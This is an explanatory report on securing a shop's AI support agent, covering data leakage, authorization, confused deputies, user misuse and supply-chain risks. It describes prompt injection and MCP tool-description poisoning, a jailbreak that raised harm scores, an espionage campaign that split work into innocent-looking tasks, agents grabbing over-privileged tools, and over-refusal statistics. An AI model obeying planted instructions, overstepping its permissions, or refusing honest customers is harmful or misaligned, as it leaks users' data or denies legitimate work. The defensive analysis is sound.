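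The shop needs logs to check what the agent actually did. But a full log also contains every order the agent looked up, and engineers without access to the order database may be able to read the log. If the shop sends its logs to an outside monitoring service, that company has a copy too.

An agent that stores different users' memories together can reveal one user's data to another. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes MemLeak, a set of experiments with invented users, in which a search of a shared pool of memories returned another user's entries. Developers could block this by giving each user a separate store, filtering by owner before the search, or checking the owner of each result.

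If the shop made its old emails searchable, the search index would be another copy of them. Such an index often stores embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and Lahjouji and Colaco warn that people can reconstruct the text from them. When the shop deletes an email, it also has to delete the index entry.

Private data in records shared between customers is the easiest to overlook. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent that saves one scientist's methods in a research group's common notes and later summarizes them for a colleague, revealing unpublished work. The shop's agent could do the same if it noted on a kettle's product page that a named customer had burned her hand on it. The note would then enter the agent's context whenever anyone asked about that kettle. Checking who owns the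 note wouldn't prevent this, because it belongs to the product.

OWASP's March 2026 guide to data security gives a longer checklist of 21 risks, including information leaking from one conversation into another and excessive monitoring data. The shop can also trace its own data by inventing a customer with a distinctive phone number, having the agent handle a refund for her, and then searching every data store it controls for that number.

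### What the safeguards cost

Narrower queries prevent the most leaks for the least effort, since an agent can't pass on what it never retrieved. For a delivery question, the lookup tool could return only the status, the expected date and the supplier's name. But if a customer asks something the designer didn't foresee, such as whether the parcel went to her old address, the agent needs another tool or has to hand the case to staff. *ToolMinimize* (2026) presents a more flexible approach, which audits and rewrites the agent's tool calls to reduce what they expose.

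The shop can also remove or mask fields before the record reaches the model. A program can easily find card numbers because they have a fixed format, but it will struggle to find private details in sentences like "I was in hospital when the parcel came". Pattern filters therefore help most with the data that agents already protect best. The model can also write a placeholder such as "[address]", which the mail software replaces with the real address, but then the model can't detect that the flat number is missing.

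There is some evidence that more cautious agents are less useful. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents in office tasks, found that agents that conveyed more of the necessary information also tended to leak more, with a moderate correlation of about 0.4. But the trade-off isn't inevitable. In Singapore's environment, Model B was both the safest and the most often fully correct, so the shop should try a better model before it accepts a less useful agent.

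Checking recipients can catch messages sent to the wrong address. In one of the Singapore scenarios, agents guessed a new employee's email address instead of looking it up, and sent messages to at least three wrong addresses. Software that allows mail only to the address on the order, or to suppliers on a fixed list, would have blocked those messages. But with this restriction, a customer who writes from a new address has to wait for a person to verify her.

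A recipient check doesn't catch information that the customer herself shouldn't see, such as her own fraud flag. Lahjouji and Colaco recommend information-flow control for builders who can adopt only one advanced safeguard. This method labels each piece of data, keeps the label when data is combined, and blocks labeled data from forbidden destinations. With a language model, it can become very restrictive. Once the model has read an internal note, anything it writes might reflect the note, so a strict system would have to block every later email to the customer. A simpler option for the shop's fraud flag is to have ordinary code read it and send the model only a notice that a person must review the refund.

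Deleting old logs reduces how much a leak can expose, but it also destroys evidence. OpenAI took almost eight weeks to document the Medicare breach. A company that deleted its logs after 30 days would have had little left to examine by then. The shop could keep full logs for 90 days with tightly restricted access, then delete the customers' text and keep only the tool names, order numbers, amounts and times. Staff could still spot a pattern of odd refunds a year later, though they could no longer read the emails that led to them.

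## Whose permissions does the agent act with?

Even a lookup tool that returns only a delivery date has to return it to the right person. Authentication establishes who is asking, while authorization establishes what that person may do. A customer who logs in with the right password is authenticated, but she isn't authorized to read her neighbor's orders.

On an ordinary website, the order system checks the rights of whoever logged in. When a customer prompts an agent to make a request, the request comes from the agent, so the shop has to decide whose rights the order system should check.

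### Three ways to give an agent access

The simplest option is to give the agent its own account. A developer creates one in the order database, lets it read every order and stores its key in the agent's software. This works even for customers who have never registered on the website. But the order system receives only the agent's name, so it can't tell whether an order belongs to the customer the agent is serving, and an error or a successful attack could expose any order in the database.

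The agent could instead act with the user's permissions. If a customer logs in and opens a chat, the shop's software can attach her login to each lookup, and the order system will return only her orders. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) treats it as correct for an agent to act with the user's permissions rather than its own higher ones. But these permissions are too narrow for the shop, because customers can't issue their own refunds.

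In other settings, the agent's permissions are too broad. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to summarize the invoices in her inbox. One message requests a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that the task was read-only, and the finance agent makes the payment with a valid credential. The payment service can verify the caller's identity, but it can't check whether the user asked for a payment or only a summary.

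A short-lived permission for one task avoids much of this. When the email about the cracked kettle arrives, ordinary code matches it to an order and issues a 15-minute permission to read that order and refund up to $45 on it. *DelegateGuard* (2026) adds a rule that agents passing work to other agents can narrow a permission but never widen it, and software outside the model enforces the rule.

It is hard to decide in advance what the task will need. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US standards institute NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions aren't fully predictable. If the customer mentions a second order halfway through, a permission that covers only the first is too narrow. Letting the model request a wider one would defeat the purpose, because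 planted text could also make it do so. A short-lived permission also doesn't prevent an incorrect refund on the order it covers.

I think the shop should still choose short-lived permissions. If a permission is too narrow, a customer has to wait for a member of staff, but an all-powerful account can expose every customer's orders.

### The confused deputy

An agent with its own powerful account can become a confused deputy, a program that uses its high privileges for someone who lacks them. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) retells the classic example of a compiler that had permission to write usage statistics in a protected directory. The compiler also let users choose a file for its debugging output. If a user chose the billing file in that directory, the compiler would overwrite it, even though the user wasn't allowed to change it.

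The compiler worked as designed when it applied its own rights to a file name the user had chosen. The same thing can happen when someone makes a plain request to an agent, so training a model to resist prompt injection doesn't solve the problem.

The guidance from the six security agencies includes a hypothetical procurement agent that fails in this way:

1. A company gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only when it first deploys the agent.
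2. Other agents come to trust whatever the procurement agent does.
3. An attacker breaks into a minor tool in the agent's workflow.
4. Through that tool, the attacker sends the agent carefully worded requests.
5. The agent changes contracts and approves payments using its own privileges. This triggers no alert, because the agent is allowed to do both.

In the agencies' example, a company's patching agent installs security updates and is allowed to write almost anywhere on the company's computers. An insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, which record network traffic. The agent does both, although the insider doesn't belong to the IT group with the authority to delete logs. If the insider was entitled to request the patch, checking the insider's rights only once, when the message arrived, would have let the whole request through. The company needed to check the patch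 and the deletion separately.

Models are poorly suited to checking whether whoever is prompting them has the authority to make a request. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that developers generally don't train models to question that authority.

An experiment by Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, supports this. They simulated workplaces in which one agent passed a person's question to a specialist agent with access to restricted records. The specialist could check what the person was allowed to see, but never did in 90 runs with ten models. Restricted information reached an unauthorized person in 70 of those runs. In the personnel scenario, salaries never leaked, but performance ratings did in 21 of 30 runs. The models may have treated pay as sensitive regardless of who was asking.

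Ma and colleagues then changed the software to send the person's permissions along with the question. None of 20 new runs leaked anything, and the agents still answered every time. That is a small sample from one model, and if the true leak rate were 10%, there would still be about a one in eight chance of seeing no leaks in 20 runs. A better reason to trust the fix is that it no longer relies on the model to check the person's permissions.

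### An order that belongs to someone else

Suppose a man emails the shop to ask when order 58213 will arrive, and the order belongs to a woman he doesn't live with. He may have mistyped a digit, be expecting a present, or be trying to find out where his former partner has moved.

The shop could tell the model to discuss orders only with the customer who placed them. But the model has to compare the sender with the name on the order, so the lookup tool must first put the woman's record into the context window. The model could then email her private data to the wrong person by mistake. The man can also try to persuade the model to share it, perhaps by writing that she is his wife and is in hospital.

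If the order system does the checking, the lookup requires an order number and a customer number, and returns a record only if they belong together. Security reviewers call this object-level authorization. The model supplies the order number from the email, but the shop's mail software must supply the customer number, because otherwise anyone who can influence the model can influence both numbers. If the numbers don't match, the tool returns "no such order for this customer", which doesn't reveal whether order 58213 exists.

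Khoo and colleagues classify a failure to verify identity or permissions as a malfunction of the tool, not the agent. This rightly makes the tool responsible for the check, since a check in the order system would still work if the team replaced the model.

The check depends on reliable authentication, because anyone can forge the sender's address on an email and not every mail system catches this. Sending replies only to the address on the order also helps, since a forger won't receive them. Changing a delivery address should require a login, because an impostor could otherwise redirect the goods.

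### Checking each call

When the agent starts up, the shop's software can allow or block its access to the refund tool. The software can't yet check whether the agent may refund $45 on a particular order, because no customer has asked for anything.

In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) audited three popular toolkits for building agents: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the payment company Stripe's agent toolkit. All three let a developer choose which tools or actions the agent gets, but none, by default, checked the specific values in each call against a policy and blocked calls that failed. A toolkit may check that an account number has the right format, but an attacker's account number would pass that check.

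Developers can add the missing checks themselves, and the toolkits are not presented as providing them. But if a shop assumes its toolkit checks refunds, its refunds may go unchecked.

Mellafe Zuvic wrote a program that checks whether an agent's calls are authorized. It blocked all 48 unauthorized calls in a fixed test, though ideally someone other than its author would test it. An earlier version had accepted a payment whose amount was NaN, a value meaning "not a number". Any greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN is false, so a rule that rejects amounts above $200 lets it through, while a rule that accepts only amounts between $0 and $200 stops it. Reviewers can usefully test for the same bug in other systems.

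Permissions can also change while the agent is working. The security agencies describe an agent that sorts support tickets and relies on authorization decisions saved at start-up. An attacker who takes over a connected scheduling component can then use account functions that should have required a new check for each request. The shop could have a similar problem without an attacker. If a manager suspends refunds at two o'clock because of a pricing error, an agent that has been processing returns since noon should stop paying refunds immediately. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that a revoked permission interrupt tasks already under way.

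### Growing access and copied keys

An agent's access tends to grow because people add permissions when something doesn't work and rarely remove them afterwards. The shop might let its agent change delivery addresses during the Christmas rush, then create discount codes for a spring sale. Each addition makes sense at the time, but by summer the agent can send discounted goods to any address, a combination nobody approved. With an expiry date, each new permission would lapse unless someone deliberately renewed it.

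An attacker who copies the agent's key can bypass the model, along with its instructions and filters, and send requests straight to the order system, which accepts them as the agent's. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn about keys that never change and keys that several agents share. If the shop's support agent and stock agent share a key, the order system can't tell them apart, and the shop can't cut off one agent without stopping the other. The agencies recommend giving every agent its own identity and keeping a register of valid keys, so that systems can refuse any key not on it.

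A key that expires after 15 minutes is useless to someone who finds it in an old log, but it gives much less protection against an attacker inside the agent's software, who can copy each new key as it arrives.

Weak protection is common on servers that connect agents to tools through MCP. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 7,973 such servers on the public internet. About 41% required no authentication, and another 29% used fixed keys or tokens. The remaining 30% used OAuth, a standard that lets a user grant an application limited access without handing over a password. Most of the open servers the researchers sampled were tests or demonstrations, but one let anyone query more than 5,000 customer-related records, including phone numbers and home addresses.

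*Exposed by Design* (2026) reports a worse figure, with 380 of 414 audited servers lacking OAuth. It also found fixed tokens that were predictable or empty. The two studies selected their servers differently, so neither figure applies to MCP servers in general. Using OAuth does not guarantee security either, as Zhou and colleagues found at least one flaw in each of the 119 OAuth servers they tested.

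### What the log has to show

When a refund turns out to be wrong, the shop needs to know who asked for it, what the model had read, and which rule or person allowed it. For the cracked kettle, a sufficient record might look like this:

| Record | Entry for the kettle refund | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|---|
| Person asking | Customer 7731, matched by email address only | Could someone have posed as her? |
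| Agent | Support agent, under its own identity | Which agent's key made the call? |
| Text in the context | The email and the order record, by reference number | Did planted text lead to the refund? |
| Model and instructions | Exact version of each | Did a recent change cause the error? |
| Permission | Refund up to $45 on this order, valid for 15 minutes | Was the agent's access too broad? |
| Approval | None required below $200, under refund rule 6 | Who is responsible for allowing it? |
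| Call and result | Refund of $45, payment completed | What actually happened? |

The approval entry is easy to neglect when the agent issues a refund under a rule, without a person's approval. In that case, the shop should record the rule, which employee set it, and when. It should also log refused calls, because forty refused lookups from one sender suggest that someone is trying order numbers at random.

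Logging only the agent's name can make misuse harder to find. In the procurement scenario, the records looked legitimate because a trusted agent had made every payment. The shop would have the same trouble if its log listed 300 refunds by "support agent", some requested by a thief with a copied key. The payment system should record the customer and the task's reference number with each refund, so that staff can look for refunds that match no email.

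The agencies rightly advise denying agents write access to these logs and having a person review any deletion request before it runs, which would have stopped the patching agent. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) goes further and requires cryptographic proof linking every agent's authority to a human grant. That seems worthwhile when several companies' agents pass work to one another, but a company with one agent probably needs only matching reference numbers in separately kept logs.

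### How often do agents take more access than they need?

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 544 simulated tasks to see whether they choose a less powerful tool when it is enough for the task. Each task came with three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones, and any of the six could complete it. The ordinary tools returned a temporary error at first. Six models turned to a powerful tool too early in more than 30% of tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 did so in under 10%.

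GPT-5.2 chose powerful tools more often after ordinary ones returned errors. It chose a powerful tool first in only 5 tasks, compared with 13 after trying one ordinary tool and 35 after trying two. A shop whose agent has both an ordinary lookup and an administrator's lookup should test the agent while the ordinary one is failing. Better still, the shop could remove the administrator's lookup.

Privilege labels help somewhat. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) repeated the tasks with eight models and added a privilege score to each tool's description. This cut premature use of powerful tools by up to 19 percentage points, while an irrelevant label in the same format didn't help. On most models, the score alone mainly delayed the switch to a powerful tool. In the most successful case, the score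 was combined with an instruction to use the least privilege, and the share of tasks completed without a powerful tool rose from 19% to 51%.

Models also make lookups that nobody asked for. In *OverAct*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 720 requests in eight fields, including online shopping, and counted about 0.7 unnecessary tool calls per request. The wording of the request made the biggest difference. Models rarely exceeded the minimum when the request was precise, but called about 2.7 times as many tools as necessary when it was vague. Many customers write emails as vague as "what's happening with my stuff?" However, the study used a strict standard, counting a tool as necessary only if the user's literal words required it, and some users might welcome the extra information.

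Zhang and colleagues offer a simple explanation. Let θ be the chance that a task needs a certain tool. Leaving out a necessary tool costs *m*, and calling an unnecessary one costs *u*. Calling the tool is worthwhile when θ*m* is greater than (1 − θ)*u*, or

θ > *u* / (*u* + *m*).

If missing a necessary call is nine times as bad as making an unnecessary one, the model should call any tool with more than a 10% chance of being useful. The paper presents this as an interpretation, not a proven mechanism, but it fits one of the results, in which the model that made the fewest unnecessary calls also missed the largest number of necessary ones. Of the five prompt changes tested, an exact list of permitted tools worked best, but someone has to know beforehand which tools belong on it.

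*FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest rates. The researchers tested ten models on choosing among "skills", which are written packages of instructions for particular kinds of work. Models failed in 36% to 53% of cases, mostly by choosing a skill with more power than the request needed. The test deliberately included broad skills that overlapped with narrow ones, so these rates are a poor guide to how often an agent with five well-separated tools would fail.

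All of these are simulations, but *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (2025) scanned the code of 2,562 real MCP applications and found 613 with risky access to files. A code scan doesn't show whether a program needs the access it has.

Official bodies haven't filled the gap. The six agencies describe scenarios but give no rates, and NIST asks questions in its concept paper. That paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), and NCCoE, the NIST center running the project, still invites comments on its page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The only figures on the share of companies whose working agents have too much access seem to come from surveys by security vendors. These surveys depend on what respondents know about their own systems, and the vendors sell products to fix the problem.

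The shop can at least list every permission its own agent holds, mark those the agent used in the past 90 days, and ask someone to justify the rest.

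## Can users misuse the agent's tools?

Suppose a customer's $45 kettle works, but she writes that it arrived cracked. Every permission check passes and the agent refunds her, because the only false thing in the exchange is her description of the kettle.

In this kind of misuse, the user causes the harm and the tools work as designed. Defenses against outsiders who hijack the agent by planting commands in what it reads, such as the user's email, don't detect this misuse because there are no planted commands.

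Some misuse hurts people who have no dealings with the company that runs the agent. A user might try to use an agent to send bulk messages, harass a former partner, prepare a fraud or break into a computer system. Other misuse hurts the company itself, through false refund claims, bulk copying of its data (scraping) or free use of a model it pays for.

Developers can train a model to refuse requests to harass someone, because such requests look wrong at any company. They can't do much about false refund claims, because these read just like true ones and the developer doesn't know each shop's refund policy.

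### What an agent adds for a dishonest user

An agent with an email tool can send a scam message as well as write it, and a shop's agent would send it in the shop's name. People are more likely to believe that their parcel needs a small extra payment if the email really comes from the shop they ordered from. If enough of them complain, mail services may start blocking the shop's legitimate emails.

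Agents also change the scale of misuse. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects AI to make hostile actors faster and more efficient without much changing their goals. Refund fraud fits that description, since dishonest customers claimed that working kettles were broken long before agents existed. A clerk who reads the same story three times in one morning gets suspicious, but the agent starts each email with a fresh context window and has no record of earlier attempts unless the shop's software supplies one. A claimant can therefore keep changing the story until one version works.

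### Harmless steps that add up to harm

Misuse is hard to spot by checking tool calls one at a time. The shop's agent routinely looks up orders, explains the returns policy and sends emails, and a user can commit fraud using only these actions.

In *Black-Box Red Teaming of Agentic AI*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that works as a restaurant receptionist, using conversations that start innocently and escalate over three to five turns. In their example, the user first asks for help finding contact information and later asks for every customer's email address. They report risk scores as high as 85% in one category, but these scores are weak evidence about ordinary agents. The researchers, who work for a security company, replaced any scenario that drew no worrying response from a baseline agent. Their score also averages the criteria an agent violated instead of counting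 conversations that ended in harm. The shop could still use the method, because a single-message test would miss the escalation.

Misuse is even harder to detect when no single request looks harmful. In November 2025, Anthropic described a spying campaign that it attributed to a group backed by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code to target roughly thirty organizations and broke into a few of them. It divided the work into small technical tasks that looked routine on their own, and told the model that it was doing defensive testing for a security company. Anthropic estimated that the model carried out 80% to 90% of the work, although it sometimes reported passwords that did not work.

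A reviewer therefore has to judge the trajectory, the full record of an agent's steps in one task. Even that may not be enough to detect refund fraud, because the pattern may appear only across several emails from the same person.

### AgentHarm

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of misuse. It has 110 openly malicious tasks in 11 categories, including fraud, harassment and cybercrime, expanded to 440 with variants. Each task requires two to eight simulated tools. In one task, the agent must find a passport forger and email an order.

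For that task, a program checks whether the agent called the search, web and email tools in the right order and wrote to the right address. A language model judges only whether the email contains a request for the passport. The harm score gives partial credit for each check the agent passes. Every task has a harmless version, such as emailing a consulate to report a lost passport, which shows what the agent can do when it has no reason to refuse.

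The researchers recorded refusals separately because the two measures can disagree. Some agents refused only after they had run several tools. GPT-4o sometimes accepted a request to encourage self-harm but then wrote a tweet discouraging it. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) also distinguishes refusing a task because it is harmful from failing to complete it, so an agent that looks for a forger and can't find one doesn't count as having refused.

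Many leading models of the time complied with harmful requests without a jailbreak. Mistral Large 2 refused 1.1% of the harmful tasks and had a harm score of 82.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 85.2% and scored 13.5%, but a fixed jailbreak text, adapted from attacks on chatbots, cut its refusals to 16.7% and raised its harm score to 68.7%. It did as well on the harmful tasks it didn't refuse as on the harmless versions (both about 82%), so the jailbreak reduced refusals without making the agent less capable. In a separate run with more random output, Claude's average harm score was 65.1%, and taking the best of five attempts raised it to 79.7%.

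These results are out of date because the models are two years old. The test is also of limited use to the shop because its users openly state what they are trying to do, while a customer seeking a refund for a working kettle would not admit that it works.

### Newer models

Later models still differ widely on the same tasks. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, measured harm scores without filters of 21.7% for GPT-5.1, 36.9% for Kimi 2.5, 55.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 77.0% for Qwen3-32B. They ran the agents in different software from the 2024 study, so these scores can't be compared with the earlier ones to measure progress.

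Anthropic gives more recent figures in its September system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model sold with different safeguards. It gave Claude Code 61 malicious requests and 61 sensitive but permitted ones, such as testing a website for weaknesses, and ran each ten times. In a separate test, it asked the models to use a computer for 112 malicious tasks, such as unauthorized data collection. Anthropic ran both tests without its additional production safeguards.

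| Model | Malicious coding requests refused | Permitted coding requests completed | Malicious computer tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 90.3% | 98.4% | 85.7% |
| Opus 5 | 83.6% | 99.7% | 93.8% |
| Sonnet 5 | 90.7% | 96.9% | 84.7% |
| Mythos 5 | 90.7% | 99.0% | 85.7% |

Of the four models, Opus 5 was the least likely to refuse malicious coding requests but the most likely to refuse malicious computer tasks. The refusal rate for one kind of task therefore doesn't reliably predict the rate for another, and none of these tasks resembles handling a support inbox.

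### Refusing the wrong people

The coding results also show that a model that refuses more malicious requests may help with fewer legitimate ones. Compared with Sonnet 5, Opus 5 let through about 43 more malicious requests out of 610 but failed on about 17 fewer permitted ones. Other releases show a similar trade-off. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. Of the models Anthropic compared, Opus 5.5, released in late September, helped with permitted security tasks most often and refused malicious ones least often.

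One explanation is that a request's wording often doesn't reveal its purpose. A website's owner and an attacker can ask for the same scan. Making a model refuse more often in general doesn't solve this. Gupta and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity linked to refusal in the five open-weight models they tested, and strengthened it artificially. Unsafe tool calls nearly disappeared, but only at strengths that also suppressed harmless tool use or made the output worse. Still, the trade-off isn't fixed, because Mythos 5 refused as many malicious requests as Sonnet 5 and completed more of the permitted ones.

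False refusals matter a great deal when nearly every customer is honest. Suppose 20 of the shop's 10,000 monthly emails ask for something harmful, and the agent refuses 90% of those and 1% of the rest. It stops 18 harmful requests and turns away about 100 honest customers, so about 85% of the people it refuses have done nothing wrong. The shop's real false refusal rate is probably below 1%, since "where is my parcel?" sounds less alarming than a request to probe a website. But the shop should measure it, and refused customers should be able to reach a person.

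To measure over-refusal, the shop needs a rule for which refusals are mistakes. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a test of agents on long tasks, counts a refusal as justified if a policy or an approval requirement called for it, and as over-refusal if the agent turned down a safe, legitimate request without a valid reason. Fixed policy checks decide the clear cases, and a language model judges the others. Under this rule, the shop would count the agent's refusal to pay $260 without approval as correct, even if the customer is annoyed.

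Here too, the agent's tool calls matter as well as its replies. *AgentBoundary* (2026) points out that older tests of over-refusal don't observe tool use. Such tests would count a promised refund as help even if the agent never called the refund tool. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) reports refusals of harmful tasks, refusals of harmless tasks, and the harm done when the agent doesn't refuse. These three measures are a sensible minimum for the shop's own tests.

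### Filters around the model

A company can also put a filter between the model and its tools to inspect each planned action before the agent carries it out. Sun and colleagues compared such filters using AgentHarm and a combined score for helpfulness and safety. An earlier filter, ToolSafe, cut Kimi 2.5's harm score from 36.9% to 6.6%, but the combined score fell from 74.6 to 68.7, which suggests that ToolSafe also stopped a lot of harmless work.

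The paper's own filter, Tri-Guard, can tell the agent to revise its plan instead of only allowing or refusing it. This would suit a case where a customer asks for a valid refund and, in the same email, for a neighbor's phone number. With Tri-Guard, Kimi's harm score was 13.3%, higher than with ToolSafe, but the combined score rose to 82.8. On GPT-5.1, which was more careful to begin with, Tri-Guard reduced the harm score from 21.7% to 13.7% and left the combined score almost unchanged, at about 80.

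Providers run their own filters, which also catch honest users. When Fable 5 launched in June, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) acknowledged that the model's safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, and reported that they triggered in under 5% of sessions. In those cases, an older model answers instead. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports higher rates from outside testers. Artificial Analysis recorded the switch on about 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions, and Vals AI reported refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. The testers' questions were harder and more technical than ordinary use, which could explain the difference. A shop that sells laboratory supplies should check whether its customers' requests trigger such filters, though a shop that sells kettles will rarely have this problem.

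Anthropic addresses part of this problem by varying safeguards according to who the user is. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a version with relaxed safeguards that organizations doing biomedical or security research can apply for. Similarly, the shop can give an immediate refund to a customer with a long, clean record but make a new customer wait.

### Misuse outside the laboratory

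On November 24, 2026, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that use AI. The attackers use agent software that others built for authorized security testing. The fullest summary is Martin (2026), *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The agents work faster and search more exhaustively than people without these tools, learn from failures immediately, and cost little to run. One of them, Artex, was reportedly used to breach the European Commission in October. The weaknesses the attackers exploit aren't new, though, and the NCSC thinks ordinary good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen.

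The NCSC's evidence comes partly from organizations that reported incidents, and the NCSC describes the current attacks as noisy and easy to detect. Its report may therefore omit quieter attacks, which makes it better evidence of a trend than of the total number of attacks.

A single developer's refusals can do little to prevent misuse, because a user refused by one model can switch to another. According to the NCSC, attackers combine the software with cheap open models or buy access to commercial ones from illegal resellers. These resellers are a reason for the shop to guard its own model key, and the NCSC warns that an attacker can now find a forgotten key in minutes.

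Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They fall into seven areas, including scams and fraud, surveillance, and illicit distillation, which means training a model on another model's output without permission. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases and warns that they aren't typical. The cases confirm that people attempt serious misuse, but a shop can't use them to estimate how many of its customers will lie about a product.

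### What limits would do for the shop

The shop should assume that the model will miss some dishonest requests, and should decide how much each tool can do for someone who makes one.

| What the user exploits | Possible misuse | Limit in ordinary code | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | Claims for goods that arrived intact | One automatic refund per customer every 90 days | A first false claim, or one person with many accounts |
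| Emails | Spam or threats in the shop's name | Replies only to an address the customer has confirmed | Messages from a stolen customer account |
| Order lookup | Collecting other people's addresses | Only the customer's own orders | Data in a stolen account |
| Supplier pages | Copying another website through the shop | A fixed list of pages and a few requests per email | Very little |
| The model itself | Free help with unrelated work | Caps on reply length and messages per day | Short unrelated questions |

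The confirmation in the email row matters because a user could place an order under a stranger's address and have the agent email that person. Until the owner of the address clicks a confirmation link, the shop should send only a fixed message that contains none of the user's text.

A limit per customer works only if the shop can tell customers apart. One person with 30 accounts could claim $200 on each and collect $6,000. The shop could link accounts that share a payment card or delivery address. But students in the same building also share an address, so a person should review matching claims before the shop refuses any.

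Identity checks can show that the order belongs to the claimant, but not that the kettle is cracked. A photo is some evidence, though image generators can produce one. A return is much better evidence, but someone has to pay the postage. Suppose the shop gets 1,000 claims a month for $45 each, 3% of them false, and return postage costs it $12. False claims would cost the shop $1,350 a month, while requiring every return would cost $12,000. Even if returns stopped all fraud, requiring them would save money only in groups of claims where more than about 27% were false. The shop should therefore ask for returns where it has a reason for suspicion, such as a customer's third broken item in a year.

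Monitoring can supply those reasons. A program could count refunds per customer and product, emails sent per hour, and near-identical complaints from different accounts. It should also count refused requests, because someone may try twenty versions of a story before one works. An alert could hold the payment until an employee has reviewed it. A batch of faulty kettles will set off the same alert, and the shop needs to know about that too. Monitoring won't catch a customer who lies once a year, and the shop has to accept that loss, as it presumably did before it had an agent.

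### Who is responsible for stopping misuse?

The model's provider writes the rules for its use, trains the model to refuse, runs filters and can cut off accounts. Anthropic's Usage Policy lists prohibited uses and sets requirements for high-risk ones, so the shop should read it before release. The provider can best recognize dangerous requests that look much the same everywhere, such as requests for malware, and notice one group doing the same thing through several companies.

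Unlike the provider, the shop knows who the customer is, what she bought and how often she has complained. It also chose the tools and the refund limit. The provider may see all the shop's customers as one user, because every request arrives with the shop's key. If one customer used the agent for a scam, the provider might suspend the key and take the whole support inbox offline. If the provider's API accepts an anonymous identifier for each end user, the shop can send one so that the provider can report a single customer instead.

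The shop also can't rely on the provider's training to catch false claims of authority. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 accepted claims of authorization it couldn't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5. If a customer writes that a manager has approved her refund, the payment software should check the shop's own records.

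## What risks come from outside components, linked agents and uncapped spending?

A dishonest customer can use only the tools the shop has connected to its agent, but whoever writes or hosts a tool can change what it does. The shop may write its own refund rules, but it will probably get the model, the toolkit that runs the agent and the mail software from other companies, whose products depend on further packages. Any of these components can be malicious from the start, turn malicious later, or imitate a product that people trust.

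### A mail tool that copied every email

In September 2025, the security company Koi Security reported on postmark-mcp, a package that let agents send email through the mail service Postmark. Postmark hadn't published it. Early versions worked normally, but version 1.0.16 added a line of code that sent a hidden copy of every email to an outside address.

A shop that tested one of the early versions would have found nothing wrong. If its software installed updates automatically, it would then have received the new version. The agent's log wouldn't have helped much either, because the model requested an ordinary email to one customer and the package added the hidden recipient afterwards. So even a model that resisted every prompt injection would have leaked the mail.

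Pinning, which means installing one exact version until someone approves another, would have protected shops that already had an early version. A shop that first installed the package after the change needed to check whether Postmark listed the package as its own. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies call publishing a malicious tool under a legitimate or similar name "squatting". They recommend a regularly verified list of approved tools and versions.

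### Tool descriptions can steer the agent

An attacker can plant instructions for an agent in a tool's description, even if the tool's code is harmless. When an agent's software connects to a tool server through MCP, the server sends back each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and notes on the inputs it expects. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) explain in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* that toolkits copy this text word for word into the context window. The model therefore reads the description before it chooses any tool, and instructions planted there work like those planted in an email.

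Suppose the shop connects a parcel-tracking tool whose description includes an instruction to send the customer's order history with every tracking request, for compliance. When a customer asks where her kettle is, the model retrieves her history with the shop's own lookup tool and sends it to the tracking company. A tool's description can cause harm even if the agent never calls that tool, because it can contain instructions to misuse a different one.

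*Weighing the Envelope* (2026) credits the security company Invariant Labs with naming the main variants. Besides hidden instructions, these include "rug pulls", in which a tool changes after people have come to trust it, and "tool shadowing", in which one tool's text interferes with another tool.

### What the MCP poisoning tests found

*When the Manual Lies* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, May 2026) presents a benchmark of attacks that use poisoned tool descriptions. Its 32 test cases cover six categories of risk: running commands, injecting code, leaking sensitive information, abusing outside communication, abusing files and bypassing permissions. In each case, a user made a harmless request, such as summarizing a document, while one of the available tools had a poisoned description. The researchers checked the sandbox for evidence of harm, such as a new file or a record of data leaving.

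| Model | Average attack success | Category with the lowest success | User's task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.7% | Running commands, 98% | 99.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (preview) | 98.0% | Outside communication and files, both 96% | 96.0% |
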